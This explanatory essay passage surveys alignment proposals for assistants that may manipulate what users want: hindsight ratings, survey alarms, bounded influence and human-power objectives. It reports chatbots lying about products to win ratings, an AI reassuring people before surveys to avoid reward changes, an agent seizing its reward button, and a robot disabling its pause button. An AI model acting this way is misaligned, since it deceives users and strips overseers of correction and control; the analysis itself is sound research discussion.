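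The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the service. When it judged the service before seeing the outcomes, the chatbots' ratings rose during training while true utility fell. The shopping chatbot's average utility ended below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when none did. When the judge saw the outcomes first, ratings and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that no television met the requirement.

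In an online study with real participants, Liang and colleagues also found that training with hindsight improved both participants' utility and their satisfaction. Models trained with hindsight on only the shopping task did better on general tests of truthfulness and sycophancy than models trained on immediate ratings. However, hindsight is easy to judge in the shopping task because the customer's requirement is known and never changes.

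Suppose instead that the chatbot can change what the customer wants. The ratings below are invented:

| What the chatbot does | Rating at once | Rating after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that a television has an 8K screen | 5 | 1 |
| Admits that none of them has one | 3 | 3 |
| Persuades the customer that 8K doesn't matter | 4 | 4 |

Delaying the rating removes the reward for the false claim, because the customer eventually sees the screen. But the customer may not experience anything during the month that changes their mind about 8K. That may be fine, since many people can't see the difference on an ordinary television. The later rating would be just as high, though, if an assistant had persuaded Alice that eating well wasn't worth the effort. The method's mathematics leaves out such cases by treating people's underlying preferences as fixed.

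Waiting can even give the chatbot more to gain from influencing the customer, just as converting Bob became worthwhile sooner when he judged the AI at the end. The simulated judge could be someone with the customer's original standards who had never spoken to the chatbot, but then the chatbot couldn't learn from a customer who had changed their mind for good reasons.

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a commenter argued that companies will have to solve reward hacking to build very capable agents at all, because an agent that fakes its results is useless. Byrnes replied that people could delay the reward until they were sure they wouldn't regret giving it. An agent told to earn a billion dollars, for example, would get its reward only after the money had arrived and its owner had checked how the agent earned it. He expects this to produce profitable agents until one is capable enough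 to seize the reward button or brainwash the person who presses it.

### Surveys as an alarm

Designers could also keep satisfaction out of the reward and use it only to check the AI. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a paper about recommender systems, does the opposite. It points out that surveys contain information that clicks don't, but users rate only a tiny fraction of what they see. It therefore suggests using a model to fill in the missing answers, then adapting the recommender's training to maximise satisfaction. That gives the recommender an incentive to influence the answers.

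Under the alternative, developers would train the AI only on features such as health and company. A separate team would survey a random sample of users and keep the answers out of the training data. Suppose the average score for company rises from 6 to 8 while satisfaction falls from 7 to 5.5. The AI may be sending strangers to visit lonely people. The survey wouldn't identify the cause, but the team would have a reason to look for one. Frey and Stutzer recommend a similar role for national happiness figures.

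Survey answers can become a target even if they are kept out of training. If a company tests 20 versions of its assistant and releases the one with the best survey results, it has optimised for the survey. If the versions are equally good and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the winner will look about 0.19 points better than average by luck alone. That does little harm. But if one version raises people's answers by half a point through flattery, the company will almost certainly choose it. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, selecting the most successful recommenders also favoured those that influenced users.

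A pass mark on a survey is safer than a ranking, because a version gains nothing by exceeding the mark, but repeated use weakens this protection. If a team uses the survey to reject half of its versions in each of ten rounds, only one in 1,024 survives. The team would therefore need to decide in advance which result would stop a release, use the survey rarely and change the questions. After a failure, it would need to find and fix the fault rather than try new versions until one passed.

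The people involved have incentives too. At Facebook, a proxy for users' well-being became a reason not to make a change that staff had proposed. An outside body could hold the survey data, so that nobody whose bonus depended on the result could adjust the survey. It is harder to keep the AI from influencing the answers. If it can plan ahead and can predict that bad answers will lead to changes in its reward, it may reassure people before they answer. Surveys at unpredictable times, through a channel the AI can't see, would make this more difficult.

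A second measure can be useful, as when a separate comparison gave an early warning about version 12 of Meta's character chatbot. A satisfaction survey could similarly warn of an incomplete list of features. But it wouldn't help if users had lowered their standards, because they would still report high satisfaction. To detect that, the team would need a randomly chosen group of people who didn't use the AI.

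### Limits on how people may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that an AI can't avoid influencing what people want. They divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, all of which change through experience. The AI tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, which includes both the objective conditions of a good life and the satisfaction of the person's preferences. It may do so only within five constraints:

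| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when the person looks back at the end |
| Bounded influence | Limited change in preferences compared with a chosen baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | No increase in factual errors that affect what the person wants |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More effort to keep options open when the AI is unsure what the person wants |

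Kanwal and Tran call these "meta-preferences", or preferences about how one's own preferences should change. They chose the five by drawing on psychology and philosophy, without asking any users, and present the list as one possible set.

The fourth constraint can distinguish two cases that people's scores can't. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, so the AI isn't allowed to convert him. Exercise doesn't make Diana's beliefs less accurate, so her trainer is allowed to nudge her. Regret is less useful here, because Bob doesn't regret his conversion once he has been influenced. But regret would count against keeping Derek in a life of poetry that he hates.

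Some harmful changes involve no false beliefs and no regret, such as coming to expect very little from life. Bounded influence is the main protection against these. If Δₜ is the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline, the AI must keep

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

where B is the total amount of influence allowed. It must also keep each Δₜ below a fixed maximum.

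Since the formula adds up distances from the baseline, a lasting change keeps using up the allowance. Suppose B is 10 and swimming lessons move a woman's tastes by 1 unit. After ten weeks she has used the whole allowance, although her tastes haven't changed since the first week. The maximum on each Δₜ limits how far she can ever be from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. Designers would have to adjust both limits for an assistant that people use for years.

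An AI can also use its allowance badly. The AI in the earlier example had a budget of 10 and used it all to lower a person's expectations, because that took 1 per point, while improving her circumstances took 2. If it may lower her expectations by no more than 2 points, it will lower them by exactly 2 and use the remaining 8 to improve her circumstances by 4, which raises her satisfaction from 5 to 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. Most of the budget then goes to real improvements, but the AI still uses all the influence it is allowed.

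Kanwal and Tran's framework depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. They suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed on their own is inadequate for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change. They haven't tested the framework, and they leave to future research how large the limits should be and how to measure preferences.

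### Aiming at people's power

Two other proposals replace both satisfaction and its usual causes with a different target. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that increases people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't try to learn what anybody wants, so it gains nothing by changing a person's wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

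For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability v that they would achieve it if they tried. The estimate allows for their mistakes, their limited knowledge and other people's behaviour. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂(v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + …)

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because they can't rely on getting any of them. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the robot for making people's choices more reliable.

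With the researchers' preferred settings, the robot counts a person who has n certain options as a loss of 1/n and tries to keep the sum of these losses small, rather than simply adding up everyone's bits. Taking away one of a person's last two options raises their loss from ½ to 1. Extra options for one other person who already has two can't make up for this, however many there are, but extra options for several people can. If three people each go from two options to four, their combined loss falls by ¾.

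Counting everybody matters because an assistant that serves one person can weaken others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies this with a simulated user and bystander and finds that increasing the user's power can reduce the bystander's, even in simple settings.

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though nobody had told it where the human wanted to go. The test doesn't show how the robot would divide power among several people, or how it would treat a real person.

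Their mathematical analysis of other situations found some desirable behaviour. If a person makes mistakes 10% of the time, for instance, the robot may ask for confirmation twice before obeying. But although the design removes the incentive to influence what people want, the robot may still give them false beliefs about one another if that helps them achieve more. It might also disable a button that would destroy it, or even one that would only pause it, if it estimated that it was very helpful.

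A more basic objection is that power is not welfare. Bits from independent choices add up, so going from two kinds of tea to 64 gives a man 5 more bits, while gaining the choice of whether to visit his daughter gives him 1. A designer could give the visit more weight, but would need reports or a theory of welfare to decide how much. A lonely man may also have every opportunity to see people and never go out. Heitzig and Potham could reply that a robot makes a safer mistake by leaving this decision to him than by trying to make him happy.

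### Standards for social roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as tutor or general assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. A good tutor explains clearly and marks honestly, even if pupils would give higher ratings to one who praised everything. Pupils' exam results and complaints could both inform the standards, but the AI would not try to optimise either.

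Roles also help determine what influence is acceptable, so the designer doesn't need a single formula that covers both a fitness trainer and a news service. The trainer may urge a tired client to exercise, since that is part of the job, but the news service should not turn its readers into conspiracy theorists.

This approach is philosophical rather than a finished training method, and developers who adopted it would still need a way to judge whether an AI met its standards. If they trained the AI on those judgements, it could learn to look like a good tutor to whoever was marking it. Some roles also have no settled standards. People have argued for centuries about what makes a good teacher, but they have had only a few years to think about what makes a good AI companion, and the companies that sell AI companions have a strong interest in the answer. If people negotiate the standards with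 an AI's help, the AI could influence those too.

Even well-established standards can serve people badly. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. A similar survey in the late 1970s found that almost all doctors preferred to tell them. An AI doctor that followed the standards of 1961 would have kept the diagnosis from its patients, and patients who didn't know the truth could hardly have complained.
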